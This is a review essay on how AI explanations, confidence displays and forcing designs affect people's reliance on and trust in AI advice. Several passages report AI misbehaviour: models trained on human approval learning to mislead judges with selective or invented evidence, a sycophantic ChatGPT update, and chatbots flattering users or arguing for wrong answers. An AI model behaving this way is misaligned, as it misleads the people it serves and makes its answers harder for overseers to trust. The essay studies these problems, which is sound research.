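The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to raise reliance and lower accuracy. Instead, the neutral explanations raised reliance most clearly, the extreme ones had less effect, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

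If an AI is right 70% of the time, following its advice 10 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, would raise accuracy by only 4 points. Any further increase in reliance on wrong advice would reduce that gain. An experiment with 40 people per group could easily fail to detect the remaining gain.

iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of real submissions to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. Evaluators screened the submissions without AI, with an AI's recommendation, or with the same recommendation and a written explanation. The recommendation alone improved their decisions. The explanation did not improve their decisions, and it made them more likely to follow the advice and less likely to challenge it when it was wrong.

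Doctors may be harder to persuade. Digital Health Insights describes a 2026 study in which trained clinicians strongly resisted explanations that did not match their own judgement. Diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% with explained predictions and by 25.8% with predictions alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with explanations, doctors' confidence corresponded better to whether they were right. Accuracy figures alone would not show this benefit, which could help a doctor decide whether to order another test.

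Members of the public seem to be worse at judging these answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People who read the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

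A longer explanation may therefore score higher on a satisfaction questionnaire, where people rate how detailed and complete it is, while making their trust less accurate.

### The "persuasion paradox" and its revision

In the abstract of *The Persuasion Paradox*, a paper posted in April 2026, Ruth Cohen and colleagues wrote that fluent explanations "systematically increase user confidence and reliance on AI", according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). In one experiment, people solved visual puzzles by choosing the shape that completes a pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its written explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the AI's estimated probability of being right.

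An August revision kept those figures but dropped the title. It also reported that error recovery did not differ significantly across the four kinds of AI support (p = .055). The November version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), concludes in its abstract that the best kind of support depends on the task, although its discussion still uses the phrase "persuasion paradox".

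The percentages are based on only 80 AI errors per group, because each group had 20 people and the AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles each person saw. People with explanations recovered from about 13 of these errors, and people with probabilities recovered from 30. If all four kinds of support worked equally well, chance would still produce differences this large in about one experiment in 18. The result is suggestive, but the groups also saw different AI models, so even a clear difference could not have shown that the explanations alone were responsible.

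Overall accuracy differed much less, because people with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers (84.2% compared with 75.8%). Combining these figures with the recovery rates gives an accuracy of 57.0% with explanations and 60.5% with probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that separated the effect of the answer from the effect of the explanation. Twenty-seven people tried each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, which was either written text or a map of the image regions that had influenced the AI. According to SmarterArticles, their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer and rose only when they saw the explanation, even though their accuracy did not improve at that stage.

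Written explanations did much better on logic questions from a law school admission test. Eighty people answered ten questions each, again with an AI that was right on six:

| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
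| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only the group that saw the AI's own explanations beat the AI's 60% accuracy, and its advantage over the other groups was statistically significant. People in this group accepted more of the AI's right answers and also corrected more of its wrong ones, so they had not simply become more willing to agree. The earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from explanations on questions from the same test. Cohen and colleagues used a newer model and much smaller groups, and chose only ten questions, so it is unclear how far the improvement would extend.

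Cohen and colleagues think the medium explains the difference between the two tasks. A logic question is already in words, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the original passage. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn the written explanation back into shapes, which takes effort. The probabilities were also less useful on the logic questions, because the model gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether or not that answer was right.

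On both tasks, people gave higher ratings to the format with the higher accuracy. On the logic questions, they rated the AI's explanations highest for clarity, understanding and trust, although the differences in trust were not significant. On the puzzles, they rated the explanations below the probabilities. In the meal experiment, by contrast, people preferred the explanations that let more errors through. Perhaps people can judge an explanation better when they have had to use it to solve a hard problem.

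### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A fluent answer from a model can also change whether people answer a question at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

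In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat that used saved answers from the model, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also measured accuracy, and in them some people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. The table gives the range of results across those three experiments.

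| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 17–35% | 1–2% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 21–41% | 2–8% |
| Answered correctly, no money at stake | 27–28% | 7–11% |
| Answered correctly, money at stake | 27–33% | 14–17% |

People with AI advice attempted more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, the average was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

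Financial incentives led people to consult the AI less and answer more accurately when it was available, but most still answered when they should have declined. Under these rules, answering pays on average only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the last experiment, which showed the AI's advice automatically, people with AI were right 14% of the time, declined 7% of the time, and were wrong the rest of the time. That works out to a loss of about 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than 1 cent for people without AI.

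Because the researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI would get wrong, these results cannot show that access to AI makes people less accurate in general. They also cannot show how often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues say remains untested. Even on these six questions, not every AI would usually be wrong, since some newer models often answered all but the hardest one correctly.

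Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants did not know it was unreliable. Someone whose usual chatbot is right most of the time may have good reason to accept its answer about a turtle, especially if they don't know the answer themselves. By Fok and Weld's strategy-based standard, a person can rely appropriately and still be wrong. The results are better evidence that people do not notice when the AI is weak on a topic.

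The advice was also brief because the researchers had told the model to keep its answers short. So a plain, confident answer may be enough to suppress doubt without detailed reasoning. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that people may have answered for other reasons, such as feeling that committing was easier once they had an answer in front of them.

### Arguments for wrong answers

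Explanations can make wrong advice harder to resist. Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported in 2025 that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest explanations did. This result is more worrying than that of Fan and colleagues, who found that people trusted persuasive explanations of wrong answers nearly as much as honest explanations of right ones.

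Jones and colleagues separated the effect of an argument from the effect of the answer it supports. In one experiment, 420 students answered questions on science, logic and probability. Each student then received wrong advice about the correct answer they were most confident in (95% confidence on average). Some saw a single message that gave the wrong answer without reasons, and 17% of them adopted it. Others could discuss the question with a language model for up to five minutes, and 42% of them adopted the wrong answer.

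Without feedback, students followed a consistently wrong model about as readily as a consistently right one, but their opinions of it partly reflected its errors. In one experiment, students rated from 1 to 7 how often the model had said something incorrect. Those with the wrong model gave an average rating of 4.0, and those with the right one gave 3.0.

When students did learn the right answers, they rated a consistently wrong model 2.5 for reliability, compared with 4.1 for a consistently right one. The wrong model still persuaded 61% of them on a final question they were unsure about. They rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead them as about equally likely explanations for the model's errors. The researchers had told the model to persuade people as effectively as possible and allowed it to make things up. The experiments therefore show how far fluent argument can mislead people,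 but are weaker evidence of how often an ordinary assistant would do so.

### Sources and grounded explanations

Readers can check an answer against its sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people to answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. When the model also gave sources, people relied less on its wrong answers and more appropriately on its right ones.

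People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Readers who see a river's length given as 300 kilometres in one sentence and 400 in another have a reason to doubt the answer. A developer trying to make explanations more satisfying might remove that reason by making the text consistent without correcting the answer.

Sources may also make people too confident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims using retrieved passages were more confident than people who used a language model's explanations, whether they were right or wrong. Both groups' average confidence in their wrong judgements was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kim and colleagues also point out that sources are unlikely to help if the links are broken or lead to low-quality pages.

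Outside experiments, chatbots often mention sources without linking to them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 368,644 chatbot answers, nearly all from before late 2025, that made a claim or recommendation and received a reply from the user. Of these answers, 31.9% mentioned research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The gap may be smaller than this, because saved conversations can omit links that users saw. Users checked or disputed 28.7% of the answers in their next message. The records do not show whether the other users trusted the answers or looked for evidence elsewhere.

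An explanation can also point to evidence in the question itself. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using tournaments with 23 experienced trivia players and 16 AI systems. For one kind of question, each team gave its own answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. An AI called RodeRunner answered carbon with 93% confidence, and one called Magicarp answered nitrogen with 87%. RodeRunner used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen. The wrong answer had the higher confidence score, but a player who read RodeRunner's explanation could find the mistake.

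Teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI would have been right 59.4% of the time. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. Grounding in evidence was also the only leading feature of an explanation that predicted both whether the AI was right and whether players chose its answer.

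Players also tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated wording from the question, but these features were less informative. The best signs that an AI was right were that its explanation showed an understanding of the question and that its reasoning held together. A system could therefore win trust by quoting the question more often without becoming more accurate.

The trivia study was observational, so explanations that cited clues may have come with easier questions or better answers. Players also seldom based their decisions on explanations. When they revised their answers with AI help, they cited explanations as the reason in 4.4% of decisions and agreement between the AIs in 54.8%.

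### When approval becomes the training target

So far, people's approval has been a way to evaluate explanations after someone has built them. Developers also use it to train language models. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. The usual formula is:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

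If A scores two points higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth raises the score only to the extent that people notice and reward it. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and people approve of 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 69%. The developer could raise this rate to 75% by making the model right 69% of the time. But training could also raise it to 75% by making wrong answers more convincing, so that people approve of 45% of them, and the developer could not tell from the approval rate which change had occurred.

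In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed that training can have this effect. They trained models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. The trained models sometimes used selective or invented evidence in their arguments, although nobody had instructed them to deceive. The models were small by current standards and the judges had little time, but chatbot users are often in a hurry too.

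Training on approval can also encourage sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened other rewards that limited sycophancy.

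OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in the test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. User approval had influenced both the training and the decision to release the model, so the final check had the same weakness as the training.

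Later experiments help explain why the ratings did not reveal the problem. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A sycophantic chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

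Users may not recognise this kind of agreement as bias. Steve Rathje and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their views, and considered the sycophantic ones unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot also made participants' views more extreme and more certain. In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with changing someone's answer.

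Sycophancy does not always increase trust or reliance, however. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), María Victoria Carro found that people who used a sycophantic version of ChatGPT trusted it less and relied on it less than people who used the standard version. The participants were answering factual questions and could check what the model told them. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right in an argument with a friend cannot check the answer this way, and may mistake agreement for good judgement.

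## Which designs improve reliance, and whether users like them

Whether people check an AI's answer depends partly on how much work checking takes. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh this work, often without noticing, against what they stand to gain from a right answer. If checking the advice is about as hard as doing the task alone, many people will accept it without checking. Designers can therefore reduce overreliance by making checking easier or a right answer worth more.

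Suppose an AI is wrong about one answer in five, and checking always gives the right answer. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would spend a minute checking.

This account could explain why explanations helped less than expected in so many earlier experiments. Some explanations saved people little work, because assessing a list of ingredients takes about as much effort as assessing the meal, and reading an argument about a law school test question takes about as much effort as reading the question.

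### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes, which they could make harder without requiring special knowledge. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a highlighted path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

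In the first experiment, with 340 people, the benefit depended on maze size. On easy 10-by-10 mazes, the highlighted path made no difference to overreliance. It made no detectable difference on 25-by-25 mazes either, although the researchers had expected one. On 50-by-50 mazes, where following a line is much easier than searching for a route, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall.

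The form of the explanation also mattered. When the researchers wrote the same path as a list of steps ("left, up, right"), people overrelied as much as they did with no explanation. Overreliance was lowest when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and in that version nobody accepted a wrong exit. But only 15 people saw that version, and each was shown only three wrong answers. Also, a real system that could detect its own mistakes this reliably could usually avoid them.

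In an experiment with 114 people, raising the reward for a right answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much people valued each kind of explanation. They had 38 people choose between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits, and they adjusted the price of the explanation after each choice. People gave up about 19 more credits per maze (just under 2 cents) for the highlighted path, which had led to less overreliance, than for the written explanation. The researchers also gave people a trust questionnaire but did not report the results, so it is unclear whether people trusted the highlighted path more.

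Mazes suit the theory unusually well because a complete path proves the answer is right. The researchers first tried questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped early because the effects seemed small. Many people said they had skimmed the passage for the answer, so the task may have been too easy for explanations to save much effort.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In a related argument, Fok and Weld propose that an explanation helps people decide well only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, and that showing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough.

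They give two examples that use highlighted text. In the first, someone asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so, and the reader can verify the answer from that sentence alone. In the second, an AI wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted praise seems to support the wrong answer, so the reader has to read the whole review to discover the mistake.

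An explanation can also reveal a bad reason without showing whether the prediction is right. If a dropout warning cites a fee the student has already paid, the officer knows the reason is wrong, but the student may still leave. The officer then has to judge the case from scratch. No explanation can fully verify such a prediction, because the outcome also depends on future events.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five of these, and all five achieved complementary performance. Of the other 24, 21 did not achieve it. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be.

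The maze experiments add a condition to their argument, which is that verification has to save people a good deal of effort before it changes what they do. A highlighted path lets people verify the answer in a maze of any size, but it reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes.

### Making people think before they accept advice

When designers can't make advice easier to check, they can use cognitive forcing functions, which make accepting the advice harder. Doctors already use similar methods, such as checklists and pauses before a final diagnosis.

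*To Trust or to Think* tested three forcing designs in 2021. One hid the AI's suggestion until people clicked a button, one asked for a first answer before showing it, and one made people wait 30 seconds. It compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals.

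| | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it named the wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% |
| Named the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Named the right ingredient across all meals | 56% | 57% |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions, from 1 to 5 | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

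The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance on the choice of ingredient, but not on the complete decision, which included the replacement. Much overreliance remained. People who worked without AI named the right ingredient in 49% of the meals that the AI got wrong, far more often than people using either kind of design.

Overall accuracy barely changed because the forcing designs also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages in the table imply that, in those cases, people named the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing designs and 72% with ordinary ones. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right more than about 80% of the time, forcing designs would make them slightly less accurate overall.

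### Whether people dislike the designs that help them

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos concluded that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. Of the three ratings in the table, only complexity differed significantly between the two kinds of design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another in ratings or performance, so the experiment gives no basis for ranking them.

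The claim rests mainly on correlations. People who trusted the system more, or wanted to use it more, did worse when the AI was wrong. As with the students and their programming chatbot, people may think better of an AI when they miss its mistakes, whichever design they use.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people writing tasks such as summarising product reviews. Each of the five tasks came with an AI-generated plan and draft, and three of the tasks contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan before judging the draft, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a comparison group did neither.

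People who considered changed steps missed significantly more errors than people who looked for assumptions, but users perceived the changed-steps exercise as more helpful. This fits the idea that people don't necessarily prefer what helps them. However, neither exercise differed significantly from no exercise in how many errors people missed, and the two exercises did not differ significantly in how demanding people found the work. This comparison of two forcing designs therefore does not show that people dislike forcing designs in general.

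The analysis also has a problem. People who looked for assumptions judged the drafts most accurately in the raw figures, but least accurately after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks. The adjustment reversed the order of all four groups and also made drafts with errors look easier to judge than drafts without them. One possible explanation is that the adjusted analysis accidentally counted wrong judgements as right ones. If so, correcting the error would strengthen the case for the assumptions exercise.

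In the maze experiments, by contrast, people paid more for the explanation that reduced overreliance. In Cohen's experiments with visual puzzles and logic questions, people also gave higher ratings to the format that made them more accurate.

Effort may explain the difference. People tend to like forcing designs less because they add work, and they like a highlighted path more because it reduces work. In the earlier meal experiment, people preferred the rule-like explanations, which also saved work, but these made it easy to accept the advice without looking closely at the photograph. A design can therefore be both popular and effective if it makes the answer easier to check, but a popular design may instead just make it easier to skip checking.

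Later results also make it less certain that forcing designs reduce overreliance. Spillner and colleagues found more overreliance among people who gave a first answer. In an experiment with 373 participants described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

Another design shows only part of an explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest route through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. On these tasks, a complete solution gave people more to check, which seems to have helped them more than the extra thinking did.

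### People who enjoy thinking hard

"Need for cognition" is a psychological term for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos measured it with four questions and divided their participants into high and low groups. The figures below show the change from ordinary to forcing designs.

| | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% to 29% | 9% to 26% |
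| Got the complete decision right when the AI was wrong | 2% to 11% | 3% to 6% |
| Reported trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.89 to 3.56 | 3.93 to 3.93 |

Only the high group improved significantly on the complete decision. The researchers concluded that forcing designs mostly help people who already do well, and may widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is mixed, because the two groups improved by similar amounts at naming the ingredient. Also, a significant improvement in only one group does not show that the groups differ.

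The trade-off between liking and performance is clearest in the high group, who gained the most from forcing designs but trusted the AI significantly less with them and were significantly less keen to use it. The low group's ratings did not change significantly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggest that the low group might accept stricter designs. They also propose interrupting people only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

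People with a high need for cognition also benefited more in the experiments with partial explanations, and in the psychiatric experiment the forcing designs failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the maze experiments, by contrast, need for cognition made no clear difference to how much the highlighted path helped on the largest mazes. On the medium mazes, an unplanned analysis suggested that the path helped people with a low need for cognition more. This would make sense if easier checking matters most to people who dislike effort, but it needs a planned test.

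### Showing confidence and known limits

A confidence figure shows people which answers deserve a closer look but does not require them to do anything. Zhang and colleagues found that it can improve calibration, and wording that reflects a language model's confidence can help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But in the 2021 meal experiment, a message showing the AI's confidence when it was uncertain did not significantly change overreliance, accuracy, trust or how much people wanted to use the system.

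Developers can also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK. Each person rated an AI's predictions about 15 photographs of skin, some of which showed melanoma. With each photograph, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

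The groups differed in what they learned beforehand. One group saw no example predictions. Another saw a confident and an unconfident example, and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same skin. The remaining groups saw examples without this warning.

People who received the warning trusted individual predictions more than people who saw no examples, with an average of 73 out of 100 compared with 67. But the warned group had also seen examples, and its trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw similar examples without the warning. The extra trust may therefore have little to do with the warning, although openness about a weakness perhaps made the system seem more honest.

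Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the gap between people's ratings and how well the AI had performed, using six measures of performance. After they controlled for differences between participants, the warned group and the group with no examples differed significantly on three of the six. The set of photographs people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in calibration of trust in individual predictions, compared with about 3% for the introductions. The researchers also found no sign that calibration improved with experience, which is unsurprising because people never learned which predictions were right.

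Participants in this experiment made no diagnoses, so it shows how a warning affected ratings but not how it affected reliance. Their ratings of trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy were also closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93). When people rate one prediction at a time, a question about trust may measure little more than how accurate they think that prediction is.

In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) judge calibration by whether people trust a better model more than a worse one, because they consider an exact match between trust and trustworthiness practically impossible to verify. Passing this easier test would help someone choose which system to buy, but it would not show that they can tell when the better system is wrong.

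### Teaching people how good they are at the task

Someone deciding whether to follow an AI also needs to know how likely they are to be right without it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this with 249 people who answered logic questions with an AI's advice. People who perform poorly often overestimate themselves, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Participants who overestimated themselves relied on the AI significantly less than others, and so missed good advice.

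He and colleagues tried to correct this with a tutorial that gave people practice questions, then showed them the right answers and explained why any wrong choices were wrong. People then judged their own ability more accurately. Reliance became more appropriate among those who had overestimated themselves, but the paper describes the overall improvement in reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant. The tutorial did not change how much people said they trusted the AI. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not clearly help with self-assessment or reliance.

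After the tutorial showed people who had underestimated themselves that they were better than they had thought, they relied on the AI less appropriately and performed significantly worse. Suppose someone is right 60% of the time but thinks they are right only 40% of the time, and the AI is right 70% of the time. That person will defer to the AI, which is the better choice on average. A tutorial that raises their confidence may lead them to reject advice they should still follow. He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial gave some people the illusion of being better than the AI. Teaching people about their own skill is therefore risky unless they also learn how good the AI is.

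### Giving evidence for each option

Forcing designs, confidence figures and tutorials all keep the AI's recommendation. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed removing it. In his approach, called evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against several options, and the person decides. For example, a student-support officer would see that few credits and unpaid fees suggest a student may leave, while good grades suggest the student may stay. The system would not predict either outcome.

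Fok and Weld consider evaluative AI a form of cognitive forcing because it gives people no recommendation to accept. They suggest it could keep people from fixing on one answer too early. They also warn that forcing people to think takes more time and effort and may make them less satisfied, so evaluative AI could face the same trade-off as the forcing designs in the meal experiment.

A variation on the maze task shows why evidence about every option can be useful. Suppose a maze has three exits and people must decide which has the shortest path. If the AI recommends an exit and shows only the path to it, they can check that the path works but not whether another exit has a shorter one. They can compare the exits if the AI shows the shortest path to each. Fok and Weld predict that only the second display would lead to complementary performance, though they did not test this.

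The evidence is harder to compare when it consists of persuasive arguments from a language model, because people may choose the option whose argument reads better. Agreement and switch rates also can't be measured without a recommendation, so an experiment would have to compare the accuracy of people's decisions with and without the evidence. It would also have to ask them separately whether they would want to keep using the system.

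## Whether trust-oriented design serves users or persuades them

Designers who try to raise trust may be helping people use a good tool or persuading them to accept a poor one. Trust scores can rise in either case. To tell the two apart, researchers have looked at what causes the trust, how accurately the explanation describes the system, and who makes the final judgement.

### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust as believing that a system will keep to a particular "contract" while accepting the risk that it won't. The contract might be that the system predicts accurately, or that it treats men and women alike. A person can trust a system on one contract and distrust it on another, so a question about trust needs to specify what the person trusts the system to do.

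Trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes it. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both accurate models and attractive screens, so a student-support officer may trust an accurate system because of its attractive screen. That trust is unwarranted because it would remain even if the predictions got worse.

This definition suggests a test. Researchers measure people's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

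To test an explanation this way, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with and without it. These invented ratings, from 1 to 7, show why:

| | Accurate system | Damaged system | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Explanation | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation raises trust in both systems but makes trust depend less on how accurate the system is. Researchers who tested only the accurate system would see a one-point rise in trust and might call the explanation a success.

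Some experiments come close to this test. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, participants learned whether each recommendation had been right, and they had more trust in a more reliable adviser. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, participants never learned the right answers, and their trust hardly changed as an aid improved. People can't adjust their trust to a system's quality if they have no evidence of that quality.

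That evidence need not come from an explanation. Jacovi and Miller call trust intrinsic if it comes from understanding the system's reasoning and finding it sound, and extrinsic if it comes from the system's record, such as its test results. An officer who trusts a system because of an independent audit has extrinsic trust. If someone secretly damaged the software, the officer would still trust it just as much, so this trust would appear unwarranted in a short experiment. A fairer test would check whether a new audit would catch the fault and whether the officer would act on it.

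The test also shows only whether trust changes, not whether people have the right amount of it or trust the right cases. Suppose a system with two possible answers is right about 90% of part-time students and 10% of full-time students, and there are equal numbers of each. Overall, it is right half the time, which is no better than chance. An explanation that revealed the pattern would let an officer accept the predictions for part-time students, reverse the rest, and be right 90% of the time. Jacovi and Miller use a similar example to argue that trusting a model to be correct means knowing when it is likely to be correct.

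They also restate the aim of explainable AI as using explanations to make systems more trustworthy, raise trust in trustworthy systems, or raise distrust in untrustworthy ones.

### Describing a model or persuading its user

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes two explanation strategies. A descriptive strategy represents the model as faithfully as the format allows. A persuasive strategy sacrifices some faithfulness to make the explanation more convincing, perhaps by shortening it or bringing it closer to what the user expects. Herman classes user trust and understanding as persuasive goals because both depend on the user's psychology, and asks when it becomes unethical to alter an explanation to persuade people.

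One of Herman's formulas shows what persuasion can cost. It gives each user a "conviction" score, *C*, from 0 to 1, for how far they prefer their own judgement to the explanation. It then penalises an explanation for departing from what the user expects:

penalty = C × Σ(user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

Suppose a designer adds this to the usual penalty for departing from the model. If the explanation is flexible enough, the lowest total penalty in each case comes from:

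explanation's prediction = (model's prediction + C × user's expectation) ÷ (1 + C)

If the model predicts an 80% risk that a student will drop out, the officer expects 40%, and *C* is 1, the explanation will describe a model that predicts 60%. The officer may find this explanation more believable, but it misrepresents the model's prediction by 20 percentage points.

Herman writes the penalty down so that designers can see and control the compromise. A team that tries several explanations and keeps the one users trust most may make the same compromise without noticing. Herman worries that a research field could do this too, because researchers publish and copy the methods that score best with users. If users favour familiar reasons, later methods will inherit that bias. Training language models on people's approval creates a similar pressure.

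In Herman's other proposal, designers would first produce the most accurate explanation they could and then simplify it, for example by cutting a decision tree from 40 levels to 10. They could then compare the two versions to see what the simplification had removed.

Under Herman's definition, most useful explanations are partly persuasive, since few people could follow a decision tree with 40 levels. Persuasion in this sense is not necessarily manipulation. An explanation that closely matches the model can also mislead, as Lakkaraju and Bastani's rules showed. A more useful test is whether the omitted information would have changed the reader's decision. By this test, an explanation can leave out a fact that moves the risk by one percentage point for simplicity, but it conceals something important if it leaves out the model's use of race.

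### Telling people what to trust or helping them judge

Dwyer (2011), in *Traces of Digital Trust*, argues that designers should not assume that trust is better than distrust. The thesis concerns strangers who meet online, not AI. It develops the idea of trust enablement, which Dwyer credits to Piotr Cofta of British Telecom, that people should be able to reach trust or distrust on their own terms.

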